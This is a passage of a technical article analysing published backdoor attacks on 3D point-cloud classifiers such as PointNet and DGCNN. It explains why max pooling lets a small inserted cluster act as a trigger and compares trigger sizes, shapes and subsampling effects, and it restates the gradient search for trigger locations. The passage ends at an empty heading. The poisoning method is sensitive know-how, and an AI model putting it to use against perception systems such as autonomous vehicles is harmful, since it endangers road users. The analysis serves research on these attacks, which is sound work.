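KITTI is the only dataset of scanned objects in either paper's main experiments, so its results are the best evidence that the attack could work on a street. However, the KITTI test is easier than a real attack in several ways.

Xiang and colleagues inserted the cluster after they had cut out the object, so it could never fall outside the bounding box. In a working car, a detector has to find the object and draw the box, and if the box leaves out the cluster, the classifier never receives the trigger. Xiang and colleagues keep the cluster close to the object to reduce this risk, but they don't measure how often a detector would include it.

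They also aligned the objects, which puts the cluster in the same place relative to every pedestrian. A car would have to estimate which way a pedestrian is facing to do the same, and an error would move the ball relative to the body. The number of trigger points is also artificial, because a program adds the cluster regardless of the object's distance, whereas a scanner records fewer points from a ball that is farther away. The requirement of at least 256 points per object had already removed the sparsest scans, which tend to be of distant objects.

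The attack also succeeds more easily when there are only two classes. If a ModelNet40 network mistakes a chair for a sofa, an attack meant to produce the label "toilet" has failed. On KITTI, any mistake about a pedestrian produces the label "vehicle", so a cluster that merely confused the network would count as a success. Confusion is unlikely to explain much of the result on PointNet++ and DGCNN, where the adversarial points changed the label of at most 1.3% of the KITTI clouds. It may have contributed more on PointNet, where they changed 18.2% for one pair and 28.5% for the other.

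An attacker who contributes training data can insert clusters with a program, as Xiang and colleagues did. Once the car is on the road, an attacker who can't edit its sensor data needs a physical object to produce the cluster. Neither group placed such an object in front of a scanner.

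## Why does max pooling make a small cluster easy to learn?

In PCBA's ModelNet40 experiments, about 16 trigger points among 1,024 were enough to change the predicted class. Max pooling helps explain why so few points are enough, because a single point can set a channel's value no matter how many other points the cloud contains.

### Critical points and the upper-bound shape

Qi and colleagues prove a result, their Theorem 2, about which points affect PointNet's output. Let $K$ be the number of pooled channels (1,024 in the standard network), let $\mathbf{u}(S)$ be the vector of $K$ maxima for a cloud $S$, and let $f(S) = \gamma(\mathbf{u}(S))$ be the output. Then every cloud $S$ has a critical set $\mathcal{C}_S$ and an upper-bound shape $\mathcal{N}_S$ such that

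$$f(T) = f(S) \;\text{ whenever }\; \mathcal{C}_S \subseteq T \subseteq \mathcal{N}_S, \qquad |\mathcal{C}_S| \le K$$

At most $K$ points determine the output. Deleting any of the others doesn't change it, and neither does adding points inside the upper-bound shape.

The proof relies on the fact that the final network $\gamma$ receives only the $K$ maxima, so two clouds with the same maxima have the same output. The set $\mathcal{C}_S$ contains one point of $S$ for each channel, chosen because it supplies that channel's maximum. It has at most $K$ points, and fewer if one point supplies several maxima. Let $\mathcal{N}_S$ contain every location $x$ where $h_j(x) \le u_j(S)$ for all channels $j$. If a cloud $T$ contains $\mathcal{C}_S$ and lies within $\mathcal{N}_S$, its maximum in channel $j$ is at least $u_j(S)$, because the point that supplied that value is still there. It is also at most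 $u_j(S)$, because no point of $T$ exceeds that value. The two clouds therefore have the same maxima and the same output.

Qi and colleagues drew an object's upper-bound shape by running points from all over a cube with sides of length 2 through the network and keeping those whose feature values exceeded none of the object's maxima. In their pictures, the critical points trace a rough skeleton of the object, and the upper-bound shape is a larger body of points around it.

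The limit of $K$ points is loose, because with 1,024 channels and 1,024 points the theorem would allow every point to be critical. Losing some critical points also usually has little effect on accuracy, probably because a neighbouring point often has nearly the same features. When Qi and colleagues deleted a random half of each cloud, PointNet's accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points.

### Why robustness to stray points does not stop a backdoor

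Qi and colleagues present the theorem as an explanation of PointNet's robustness. A stray point inside the upper-bound shape has no effect, so a little noise is unlikely to change the output. They tested this by scattering outliers evenly through the sphere that holds the object. The network was still more than 80% accurate when outliers made up 20% of the points, or about 205 out of 1,024. However, they say the network is robust to outliers "if it has seen those during training".

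The condition matters because the theorem holds for every feature function $h$, including one learned from poisoned data, and sets no minimum size for the upper-bound shape. If the training clouds contain outliers and are correctly labeled, the network can reduce its loss by giving low values to points in empty space, which enlarges the upper-bound shapes. When clouds with an inserted cluster have a false label, it can reduce its loss by giving the cluster's location a high value in some channel, so the upper-bound shapes exclude that location. The same architecture can therefore learn to ignore 205 scattered points or to change its answer because of 16 clustered ones.

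Theorem 2 also implies that a trigger can work on a PointNet without alignment networks only if at least one trigger point exceeds the object's own maximum in at least one channel, which makes it a critical point of the combined cloud. Otherwise, every trigger point would lie inside the object's upper-bound shape, and adding the cluster would leave the output unchanged.

By this reasoning, training with scattered outliers might weaken a backdoor. A ball of radius 0.04 fills 0.0064% of a sphere of radius 1, so with 205 outliers per cloud, about 1.3% of clouds would have an outlier in any given ball of that size. Across PCBA's 8,843 clean clouds, roughly 116 correctly labelled clouds would have a point where the trigger would be, compared with 15 poisoned ones. A single point there would no longer be a reliable sign of the target class, and the network would have to learn a more specific pattern,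 such as several points arranged around the location. This is only an estimate, and it doesn't show whether the network could still learn that pattern.

### A network with four channels

Suppose a PointNet has only four channels. The first three respond to the shapes of objects, and the fourth has little use. A point in the cluster has the features (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) in a network trained on clean data and (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9) in one trained on poisoned data. For simplicity, $h$ is otherwise the same in both networks.

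| Object | Maxima without the cluster | With the cluster, clean network | With the cluster, poisoned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | (0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.3, 0.6, **0.9**) |
| Lamp | (0.4, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.8, 0.3, **0.9**) |
| Airplane | (0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.6, 0.9, **0.9**) |

In the clean network, the cluster point lies inside all three upper-bound shapes and has no effect. In the poisoned network, it sets the fourth maximum to 0.9 for every object.

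The final network can turn this into a false label with a simple rule. Suppose the score for "toilet" is $10(u_4 - 0.5)$ and each object's correct class has a score of 3. Without the cluster, the toilet score is −2 for the lamp and −3 for the chair and the airplane, so all three predictions are correct. Adding the cluster raises the toilet score to 4 for all three, so the network labels each one "toilet".

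The backdoor barely reduces clean accuracy in this example because the fourth channel stays low whenever the cluster is absent. The cluster doesn't change the first three maxima, so $\gamma$ could learn a rule that applies only to chairs or one that applies to every class.

A second cluster point with the same features would not change the max-pooled output. Li and colleagues note that the trigger object could be as small as a single point. Extra points still help when the trainer keeps only a random subset of each cloud, because they raise the chance that the subset includes at least one cluster point.

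A channel that detects points in one region is an ordinary PointNet feature. Qi and colleagues plotted 15 randomly chosen channels and found that they respond to regions of various shapes scattered across the whole space. Their proof that PointNet can approximate any continuous function of a point set uses such detectors. It divides space into cells and gives each cell a channel

$$h_k(x) = e^{-d(x,\,\text{cell } k)}$$

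where $d$ is the distance from the point to the cell. The value is 1 inside the cell and falls towards 0 away from it, so the maximum over all points shows whether any point occupies the cell. A cube with sides of length 1 contains 1,000 cells with sides of 0.1, about as many as PointNet has channels. Qi and colleagues say that real networks divide up space more cleverly than this. Still, the construction shows how little a backdoor requires, since one such cell around the cluster would be enough.

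### What average pooling would change

Average pooling gives every point the same weight. If $n$ object points have the mean value $a_j$ in channel $j$, and $m$ cluster points each have the value $v_j$, the pooled value is

$$\frac{n\,a_j + m\,v_j}{n+m}$$

When 32 cluster points are added to 1,024 object points, the cluster has 32/1,056, or about 3%, of the weight in an average. Suppose the object's mean in the fourth channel is 0.1 and each cluster point has the value 0.9. The cluster raises the average to only 0.124, whereas it raised the chair's maximum from 0.2 to 0.9. To raise the average by the same 0.7, each cluster point would need a value of about 23. At the 1.5% share in PCBA's ModelNet40 experiments, the effect on the average would be even smaller.

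This makes the trigger harder to learn, but not impossible. If the fourth channel were zero for every clean point, even a small average would reveal the cluster, and $\gamma$ could multiply it by a large weight. Xie and Tong report a theoretical result that, when every set has the same number of elements, networks that sum their features are strictly more expressive than PointNet. For clouds of a fixed size, an average is a sum divided by a constant, so a network with average pooling can represent a trigger detector. However, it has to distinguish the cluster's small effect from the ordinary differences between objects.

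Max and average pooling differ more sharply when the number of points can vary without limit. Xie and Tong describe a proof that any function both kinds of network can approximate uniformly must then be constant. For example, repeating each of the object's 1,024 points a thousand times, while leaving the 32 cluster points alone, changes no maximum but reduces the cluster's share of the average from 3% to about 0.003%. Because max pooling registers whether any point has a given property, rather than what share of the points have it as average pooling does, a trigger only has to be present.

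Other fields use this property of the maximum on purpose. Xie and Tong describe CytoSet, a network that predicts a patient's clinical outcome from protein measurements of many individual cells. It uses max pooling to detect strongly responding cells.

### How training strengthens the detector

Max pooling also determines which points training can learn from. For any weight $w$ in the feature network $h$, the gradient of the loss $L$ is

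$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j(x_{i^*(j)})}{\partial w}$$

where $x_{i^*(j)}$ is the point that supplies the maximum in channel $j$. All other points contribute zero in that channel. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, point out that this leaves a fraction $(n-1)/n$ of the features out of the learning. With 1,024 points, that is 1,023 of the 1,024 values in each channel.

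If a poisoned chair is labelled "toilet" and a larger $u_4$ would make "toilet" more probable, training raises $h_4$ at the point that supplies the maximum. If that is a cluster point, the whole correction for the channel goes to the cluster's location. The next poisoned chair has its cluster in the same place, so its correction points in the same direction. Each increase also makes the cluster more likely to supply the maximum next time. Clean clouds do little to reverse the change if few of them have points at that location.

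With average pooling, every point receives an equal share of the correction. The 32 cluster points together would receive about 3% of it, and the object's points, which differ from chair to chair, would receive the rest.

The argument has a gap at the start of training, because a cluster point that supplies no maximum receives no gradient. In the clean four-channel network above, training therefore couldn't strengthen the cluster's features directly. Real victim models avoid this because they train on the poisoned clouds from the beginning, with random initial weights. Among 1,024 random channels, a cluster beside the object probably supplies a few maxima by chance. For example, if a channel measured distance in one direction, the furthest point in that direction would supply the maximum, and a cluster off to one side contains the furthest point in many directions. All points also share the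 weights of $h$, so updates from the object's points change the cluster's features too.

The cluster's location should therefore affect how easily the classifier starts to learn the trigger. Xiang and colleagues likewise consider an optimised location necessary for the victim classifier to learn it.

### Which points are critical in poisoned networks

Xiang and colleagues checked whether PointNet uses the cluster as this account predicts. They took one poisoned training cloud from each of their 36 attacks, passed it through the PointNet trained on that attack's data, and plotted the critical points. In all 36 clouds, some of the trigger points were critical.

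This agrees with the account, but it is weaker evidence than the perfect score makes it seem. By Theorem 2, a trigger can change the output of a PointNet without alignment networks only if it contains a critical point, so a successful attack would almost certainly have produced the same picture. The full PointNet also has alignment networks, which are small PointNets that use max pooling to compute a matrix that transforms every point. A cluster could change this matrix, and with it the features of the object's own points, without containing any point that is critical in the final pooling. The pictures make it less likely that the backdoors work only by changing the matrix.

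The pictures also lack a comparison with an unpoisoned PointNet, and a cluster in otherwise empty space might well supply some maxima in any network. All 36 clouds came from the training data, although the high success rates on test clouds make it unlikely that new clouds would look very different.

An intervention would be better evidence of cause. An experimenter could find the channels in which a trigger point supplies the maximum and reset them to the object's own values. Resetting all of them would restore the original prediction by construction, at least without alignment networks, so the experimenter would measure how few resets are enough to restore it. The real network would resemble the four-channel example if one or two were enough, but if it took hundreds, the backdoor would be a diffuse change in the feature vector.

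In the same experiments, Xiang and colleagues compared the features of poisoned chairs and real toilets in one poisoned PointNet, using the last layer before the class scores. The two groups did not separate. The layers after the pooling had apparently given chairs with the cluster features very similar to those of toilets. The trigger's own signal should therefore be easier to find in the pooled maxima than in the last layer.

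### Earlier evidence from adversarial examples

Critical points had already featured in research on adversarial examples. In *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest number of points an attacker must move to make a trained classifier fail. Their method minimises a weighted sum of the number of moved points, the distance between the original and altered clouds, and a penalty that disappears once the prediction is wrong. On ModelNet40, it fooled PointNet 89.4% of the time and moved an average of 36 of the 1,024 points.

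The method started from randomly selected points and had no information about which were critical. About 50% of the points it chose were critical, and about 80% were either critical or among the five nearest neighbours of a critical point. On a dataset of real indoor scans, Kim and colleagues also tried starting from the critical points. This reduced the average number of points the attack needed from 37 to 29 and lowered its success rate from 90.2% to 88.0%.

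The overlap arises partly because the method follows gradients, which in a PointNet reach only the points that supply maxima. Its significance also depends on how many of a cloud's points are critical, since a random choice would include some of them. Being critical does not by itself make a point an effective target. When Kim and colleagues tested an older method that moves only critical points, it fooled PointNet just 19.0% of the time.

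The evidence also bears only indirectly on backdoors, which change $h$ itself.

### Networks that pool neighbourhoods first

In PointNet++ and DGCNN, a point's features depend on its neighbours, so Theorem 2 does not apply to individual input points. Adding a point can change the features of the points around it, even if none of its own features is a maximum. A version of the theorem still holds for the final pooling in PointNet++, but the critical elements there are summaries of regions.

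In PointNet++, a cluster point must first supply a maximum within some neighbourhood, and that neighbourhood's summary must then supply one at the next level. A cluster that stands apart from the object should do both easily. With 512 centres among 1,024 points, at least one of the cluster's 16 or so points is likely to be a centre. If the neighbourhood around it contains only cluster points, they supply all of its maxima. The summary can also describe a small, tight ball of points, which is more distinctive than a single point at an unusual location.

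In DGCNN, if 16 trigger points remain after sampling and the cluster is well separated from the object, each trigger point's 20 neighbours are the other 15 trigger points and five points from the object. Each trigger point's first-layer features therefore describe the cluster together with the nearest part of the object. The final vector may include a sum alongside the maximum, but only the sum would dilute the cluster's contribution.

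PCBA succeeded about equally often on all three networks, so there is no sign that pooling neighbourhoods first protects a network. Kim and colleagues' adversarial attack makes an instructive contrast, because it finds DGCNN much harder to fool than PointNet:

| Network | Success of the minimal attack, ModelNet40 | Points moved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.4% | 36 |
| PointNet++ | 88.8% | 59 |
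| DGCNN | 62.2% | 107 |

DGCNN resists small changes at test time, but evidently not changes to its training data. The 36 pictures of critical points cover only PointNet, so the explanation of how the other two networks learn the cluster is an inference from their design.

### Other kinds of pooling

Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of pooling in otherwise identical networks, although their attack was not a backdoor. They trained PointNets adversarially on ModelNet40, altering each training cloud to increase the network's error while keeping its correct label. They then attacked the networks by shifting existing points, without adding any. Each point could move up to 0.05 along each axis, in clouds whose coordinates ran from −1 to 1.

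| Pooling | Accuracy on clean clouds | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Attention | 73.5% | 22.1% |
| Sorted, with learned weights (FSPool) | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| Sorted, with a small network (DeepSym) | 82.7% | 33.6% |

Max pooling did worse than every alternative except median pooling. Sun and colleagues attribute this to how max pooling passes gradients. The attack can shift all 1,024 points, but each training step sends the gradient through only one point per channel.

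It would be a mistake to read the table as a ranking of resistance to inserted clusters, and the median shows why. Most of these methods are weighted sums of sorted values. If $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_n$ are the values in one channel, the pooled value is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\, s_i$$

Max pooling uses only the largest value in a channel, $s_1$, average pooling gives every value the weight $1/n$, and median pooling uses the middle of the sorted list. If 32 cluster points have the highest values in a channel, they replace $s_1$ but move the middle of the list by only 16 places out of 1,056. Median pooling should therefore resist an inserted cluster very well, but it has the lowest accuracy when an attacker can shift every point slightly.

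FSPool and DeepSym could both still learn to detect a small cluster. FSPool learns the weights $W_i$ during training, so poisoned data could lead it to put more weight on the first few sorted values in a channel, which would make it behave like max pooling there. DeepSym passes the sorted values through a small network, which can also reproduce the maximum.

Attention pooling could be even more vulnerable. It computes a score for each point, converts the scores into weights that are proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$ and add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the features. If 32 cluster points all score about 3.5 higher than the 1,024 object points, they receive half of the total weight. In the version Sun and colleagues tested, a point has the same weight in every channel, so the cluster would change the whole feature vector rather than just one entry.

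PointBA-I succeeded almost as often on PointCNN as on PointNet, which is the best evidence that a backdoor doesn't need max pooling. PointCNN handles the order of the points differently, by learning a permutation matrix according to Sun and colleagues, and its core operation is a convolution. Tang and colleagues' traffic-sign experiments showed that image classifiers also learn backdoors from a small patch, even though these classifiers usually take maxima only over small windows of pixels, such as 2 × 2.

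Flexible networks with many kinds of architecture can thus learn local triggers. Max pooling's particular contribution is probably to let a very small share of the points strongly affect how any object is classified. PointCNN differs from PointNet in much more than its pooling, so the small gap in their success rates doesn't measure that contribution. A cleaner test would be to train the same PointNet on the same poisoned clouds with maximum, average, median and attention pooling in turn, and count how many trigger points each version needs.

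## How many points does the cluster need, and does its shape matter?

If a single trigger point can set a channel's maximum, a cluster should need very few points. Xiang and colleagues tested this by repeating three of their attacks (chair to toilet, vase to curtain and laptop to chair) with 5 to 40 inserted points, in steps of 5, instead of always 32. They scattered the points at random inside a ball and kept the locations from the main experiments. Each cloud had 2,048 points before the insertion, and the network received a random 1,024 of the total. All three attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time at every cluster size when no filter removed suspicious points first.

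The smallest cluster makes up only 0.24% of the cloud. On average, two or three of its five points reach the network.

### What subsampling does to five points

Each trigger point has roughly a one-in-two chance of being dropped, so the chance of losing all five is

$$0.5^5 = 0.03125$$

or about 3%. (Counting exactly, with 1,024 points drawn from 2,053, gives 3.15%.) When this happens, the network receives an ordinary chair and the attack can't work. Xiang and colleagues report that the success rates with five points do fall by about this much.

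One surviving trigger point is apparently enough in most clouds. Exactly one of the five points survives in 5/32 of cases (16%), and none survives in 1/32 (3%). If the network needed at least two, the attack would therefore lose about 19% of its successes, and its success rate would drop from about 95% to about 77%. All three attacks stayed above 80%.

The match with 3% is rough, though. A loss of 3 percentage points is only about three test chairs or vases and could be chance. With about 20 test laptops, a change of exactly 3 percentage points can't occur.

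More generally, if the trainer keeps a share $q$ of the points, a cluster of $m$ points disappears entirely with a probability of about $(1-q)^m$:

| Share of points kept | 1 trigger point | 5 points | 10 points | 32 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 25% | 75% | 24% | 5.6% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 3.4% |

Subsampling also affects training. If the attacker inserted only one point, about half of the poisoned chairs in each pass would reach the network without a trigger but still labelled "toilet", and about half of the test clouds would lose the trigger too. With five points, only one poisoned cloud would lose its trigger every two passes on average, assuming that the trainer draws a new random subset each time. The attacker doesn't know how many points the trainer will keep, so there is good reason to insert more than the network needs.

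The sweep has two limits. It probably changes the cluster's size along with its number of points, because Xiang and colleagues fit the ball's radius to the spacing of each object's points. At the same spacing, one eighth as many points fill a ball about half as wide. For each attack, they also inserted the same number of points in training and testing, so the sweep doesn't show whether a network trained on 32-point clusters would respond when a scanner records only five points from a distant ball.

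### Four arrangements in the same place

The main PCBA experiments always use 32 points and vary their arrangement. The regular sphere has four rings of eight points and is identical in every cloud. Its points are evenly spaced in angle but not in distance, so neighbours are 0.028 apart on the two middle rings and 0.012 apart on the rings near the poles. The other three arrangements change from cloud to cloud. In the random ball, each point has its own random distance from the centre, up to a fitted maximum, so the points crowd towards the middle. The half sphere keeps only the points on one side of a plane through the centre, and the plane's direction is random in each cloud.

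The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over the seven ModelNet40 pairs and the two KITTI pairs.

| Arrangement | PointNet, ModelNet40 | PointNet++, ModelNet40 | DGCNN, ModelNet40 | PointNet, KITTI | PointNet++, KITTI | DGCNN, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular sphere | 94.0 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 92.8 | 95.9 | 96.7 |
| Random sphere | 96.0 | 96.9 | 93.9 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 95.0 |
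| Random ball | 94.9 | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 96.4 |
| Half sphere | 96.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 91.2 | 88.6 | 92.8 |

On ModelNet40, all twelve averages lie within 4 points of each other. The regular sphere has the lowest average on PointNet and DGCNN, even though the network sees exactly the same shape in every poisoned cloud. A network can evidently learn the trigger even when the arrangement is different in every cloud. Xiang and colleagues conclude that, at a fixed location, the arrangement has little influence on learning, which would give an attacker more freedom to choose a physical object that suits the scene.

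KITTI is a partial exception, because the half sphere has the lowest average success rate there on all three networks. Most of the gap comes from the human-to-vehicle pair. On PointNet++, the half sphere succeeds 87.6% of the time for this pair, while the other arrangements reach at least 97.3%. With 331 test clouds, a gap of almost 10 points is too large to be explained by the choice of test clouds, although it could partly reflect differences between training runs. One possible reason is that a half sphere's points are centred about half a radius from the ball's centre, in a direction that changes from cloud to cloud. The attack still works in most cases, but the claim that shape hardly matters would be most useful for the half sphere, which is meant to imitate a real scan, on the pair closest to the pedestrian with the ball, and the evidence for it is weakest there.

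Xiang and colleagues always tested a network with the arrangement it was trained on, so they didn't measure whether a network trained on a full sphere would also respond to half of one.

### Cubes, cylinders and a single position

Li and colleagues compared more distinct shapes on PointNet++. For both PointBA-I and the clean-label attack, PointCBA, they replaced the sphere with a cube, a cylinder and a "one-point" trigger, keeping the other settings the same. The table gives success rates in percent, with the sphere from their main experiments for comparison.

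| Trigger | PointBA-I, ModelNet10 | PointBA-I, ModelNet40 | PointBA-I, ShapeNetPart | PointCBA, ModelNet10 | PointCBA, ModelNet40 | PointCBA, ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 97.5 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 53.8 | 66.0 | 48.6 |
| Cube | 99.7 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 53.0 | 64.3 | 45.9 |
| Cylinder | 99.2 | 99.0 | 97.9 | 50.6 | 62.0 | 47.4 |
| One-point | 97.0 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 45.9 | 58.2 | 43.8 |

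With false labels, all three new shapes succeed between 96.7% and 99.7% of the time, and clean accuracy stays within 1 percentage point of an unpoisoned network's. The one-point trigger does slightly worse than the sphere on each dataset. The gap is larger for PointCBA, at 5 to 8 percentage points, so a trigger that takes up some space seems to help when the backdoor is hard to learn. With false labels, success rates are so close to 100% that there is little room for such a gap.

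It isn't clear whether the "one-point" trigger is one replaced point or about 30 points replaced by copies of the same position, which would look the same in a picture. Li and colleagues don't give the number, but several details suggest copies. They say that only the form of the trigger differs from the main experiments, where the object has about 30 points. In their main paper, they also say the trigger object can be "degenerated to one point". Shrinking the object in this way makes all the rows of $\mathbf{B}$ in the replacement formula equal but doesn't change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, which sets the number of replaced points.

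In a trained PointNet, 30 copies of a point have almost the same effect as one, because they produce exactly the same maxima in the alignment networks and the final pooling. The only difference is that 30 copies replace 30 of the object's points instead of one, and PointNet tolerates much larger losses.

Duplicating the trigger point can matter in networks that use neighbourhoods. In DGCNN, a lone trigger point would have 20 neighbours on the object, so its first-layer features would describe its distance and direction from the object. With 30 copies at the same position, each has 29 neighbours at distance zero, more than enough to fill its 20 connections. Each copy would then connect only to other copies in the first layer.

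PointNet++, the network in Li and colleagues' test, lies between these two cases. It takes a maximum within each neighbourhood, which ignores copies, but it also limits how many points it gathers around a centre. If the trigger is close to the object, copies can displace some of the object's points. If the trigger is far enough away to have a neighbourhood to itself, one point should give about the same summary as 30. The result therefore probably indicates fairly well what a true single point could do on PointNet++, provided that the point always reaches the network. Li and colleagues didn't test the one-point trigger on DGCNN, where the choice between copies and a single point could matter more.

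### When the size of the trigger varies

An attacker who trains a backdoor with a computed sphere may later carry a ball that is slightly too large or too small. Li and colleagues' variable trigger bears on this. They draw its scale factor from

$$\alpha \sim \mathcal{U}(1-\lambda_\alpha,\; 1+\lambda_\alpha)$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution and $\lambda_\alpha$ sets how much the size can vary. With $\lambda_\alpha = 0.2$, for example, a sphere of radius 0.05 would range from 0.04 to 0.06. They varied the sphere's size and position together and found that PointBA-I was "not sensitive" to such changes. Random scaling made no significant difference to PointCBA either, although random shifts did.

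The random scaling that barely weakened PointBA-I in the augmentation test is a different kind of change, because the trainer rescales the whole cloud, including the trigger, by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. If scaling multiplies the coordinates, a sphere of radius 0.05 ends up with a radius between 0.035 and 0.065. Its centre starts close to the origin, at (0.05, 0.05, 0.05), so it moves by at most 0.015 along each axis.

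Both tests suggest that an attacker doesn't need to match the trigger's size exactly, but the training data in both included a range of sizes, so they don't show that a network trained on a single size would respond to another. Varying the size in the poisoned clouds is therefore the safer choice for an attacker who expects to use a real object. Neither group trained on one shape and tested on another, such as a sphere in the training data and a bag on the street.

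### How much a larger trigger helps

Most of these attacks succeed so often that a better trigger could hardly improve their success rates. *PointNCBW* (2024) leaves more room for triggers to differ, because its backdoor is harder to plant. It uses the backdoor to protect a dataset. The owner inserts a trigger into some of the clouds, without changing their labels, to recognise models trained on the data without permission. Such a model should misclassify objects of one chosen class when the owner adds the trigger to them. The table gives the share of these objects that PointNet misclassifies on ModelNet40.

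| Trigger | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sphere, radius 0.025, 50 points | 82.1% |
| Cube, side 0.05, 50 points | 83.0% |
| Sphere, radius 0.05, 50 points | 85.1% |
| Sphere, radius 0.025, 20 points | 80.4% |

Doubling the radius raises the attack success rate by 3 percentage points, and removing more than half of the trigger's points lowers it by less than 2. Each setting has only one published figure, so even these small differences may partly be chance. But the backdoor fails almost a fifth of the time, which leaves room for improvement, so changing the size or shape should have had a clearer effect if either were decisive.

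Shan and colleagues found that about 10 trigger points can be enough for an ordinary false-label attack. They used a sphere with 1% of the points in a 1,024-point cloud and poisoned 1% of the training set. With a single target class, PointNet assigned at least 99.9% of the triggered clouds to the target on ModelNet10, ModelNet40 and ShapeNetPart. PointBA-I's main experiments used three times as many trigger points and five times the poisoning rate. In Shan and colleagues' tests, no subsampling step removed trigger points, so all of them reached the network.

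A bigger cluster mainly helps the trigger survive when some of its points are removed. When Xiang and colleagues repeated their tests of different cluster sizes with an outlier filter, the attacks needed at least 15 inserted points, instead of five, to keep their success rate above 80%. But a bigger cluster is also easier to see. Li and colleagues consider the one-point trigger the hardest for a person to notice. Shan and colleagues keep their sphere's radius at 0.05, so it takes up about 0.05% of the volume of the cube around the cloud, because they expect a larger sphere to attract attention.

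## Does it matter where the cluster sits?

The number and arrangement of the trigger points make little difference to PCBA as long as no filter removes them. Xiang and colleagues write that the attack's effectiveness instead "mostly depends on the spatial location" of the cluster, and they use a surrogate network to search for a good one. Li and colleagues put their sphere in the same corner of every cloud without searching, and their attack, PointBA-I, still succeeds slightly more often than PCBA.

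### PCBA's location problem

PCBA's attacker wants a location where the victim will learn the cluster easily, but also one close to the object, so that a scanning system captures both in the same bounding box. Xiang and colleagues combine the two aims in one optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\mathbf{c}}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_s|}\sum_{\mathbf{X}\in\mathcal{D}_s} d(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{X}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_s|}\sum_{\mathbf{X}\in\mathcal{D}_s} p(t\mid \mathbf{X}\cup\{\mathbf{c}\}) \;\ge\; \epsilon_0+\epsilon$$

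$\mathcal{D}_s$ contains the attacker's own clouds of the source class, and $d(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{X})$ is the distance from $\mathbf{c}$ to the nearest point of the cloud $\mathbf{X}$. The surrogate's probability for the target class is $p(t\mid\cdot)$, and $\epsilon_0$ is its average over the unaltered source clouds, usually close to zero. The attacker chooses $\epsilon$, the amount by which this average must rise. (In PointBA, the same letter stands for the poisoning rate.)

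The attacker looks for the location closest to the chairs, on average, where adding one point raises the surrogate's mean probability of "toilet" by at least $\epsilon$. The search uses one point for simplicity, but the attacker could insert a small cluster instead.

In the main experiments, $\epsilon$ is 0.02, which is a weak requirement. Suppose the attacker has 25 chairs and the surrogate gives each a probability of 0.001 of being a toilet. The added point could satisfy the constraint by raising all 25 probabilities to 0.021, or by raising one to about 0.5 and leaving the other 24 unchanged. The surrogate may therefore still classify every chair correctly.

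The constraint rules out locations where the point has no effect. In a PointNet without alignment networks, adding a point inside a chair's upper-bound shape does not change the output, so an acceptable location must lie outside that shape for at least one of the attacker's chairs.

### How the search works

The search repeatedly moves $\mathbf{c}$ to reduce

$$J(\mathbf{c},\lambda)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_s|}\sum_{\mathbf{X}\in\mathcal{D}_s}\Big[\lambda\, d(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{X})-\log p(t\mid \mathbf{X}\cup\{\mathbf{c}\})\Big]$$

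where $\lambda$ sets the importance of distance. The published procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random starting location from a standard normal distribution around the origin, and set $\lambda$ to a tiny value such as $10^{-5}$.
2. Compute the gradient of $J$ with respect to $\mathbf{c}$ and move $\mathbf{c}$ against it by 0.01 times the gradient.
3. Add a point at the new location to every source cloud and compute the surrogate's mean target probability.
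4. If the mean has reached $\epsilon_0+\epsilon$, multiply $\lambda$ by 1.5, and save the location if it is closer to the clouds than any saved before. If not, divide $\lambda$ by 1.5.
5. Return to step 2, for 3,000 rounds in total.

At the start, $\lambda$ is so small that the search optimizes almost only for a higher target probability. Once the constraint holds, $\lambda$ grows by half in every round, which takes it from $10^{-5}$ to above 1 in 29 rounds, and the distance term pulls the point towards the objects. If the point comes so close that the constraint fails, $\lambda$ shrinks and the probability term dominates again. The point therefore tends to hover around the edge of the acceptable region, and the procedure keeps the closest acceptable location it has found.

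A single run can end at a poor location, so Xiang and colleagues used ten random starts for each attack and kept the best result. Repeated starts are especially useful with a PointNet surrogate. If the added point doesn't supply the maximum value of any feature in any cloud, moving it slightly has no effect on the output, so the probability term gives the search no direction. Starts in empty space are less likely to have this problem, and about 80% of starts lie more than 1 unit from the origin, outside the sphere into which PointNet's standard preparation scales each object.

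### Why should a push towards the target class help?

Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker's and the trainer's clouds follow the same distribution. Two networks trained on such data should broadly agree on which clouds look like typical toilets and which like typical chairs, even if their boundaries between the classes differ. If the cluster makes a chair look slightly more like a toilet to the surrogate, it should do the same for the victim. The poisoned chairs then lie nearer to the toilets, so the victim's decision boundary has to change less to fit the false labels.

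This is plausible, but the effect is small. In the example above, raising a chair's probability of "toilet" from 0.001 to 0.021 lowers its cross-entropy loss under the false label from about 6.9 to 3.9. The classifier is still far from labelling the chair a toilet, so most of the change has to come from training.

The argument is also weaker because adversarial examples often don't transfer. If 32 points optimised on the surrogate usually fail to make the victim misclassify, a rise of 0.02 from a single point is weak evidence of how that point would affect the victim. Moving a boundary is also only a metaphor, because the victim trains from random weights on the poisoned set and never has a clean boundary to move. Experiments are needed to determine whether the search helps.

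### Fifty random locations

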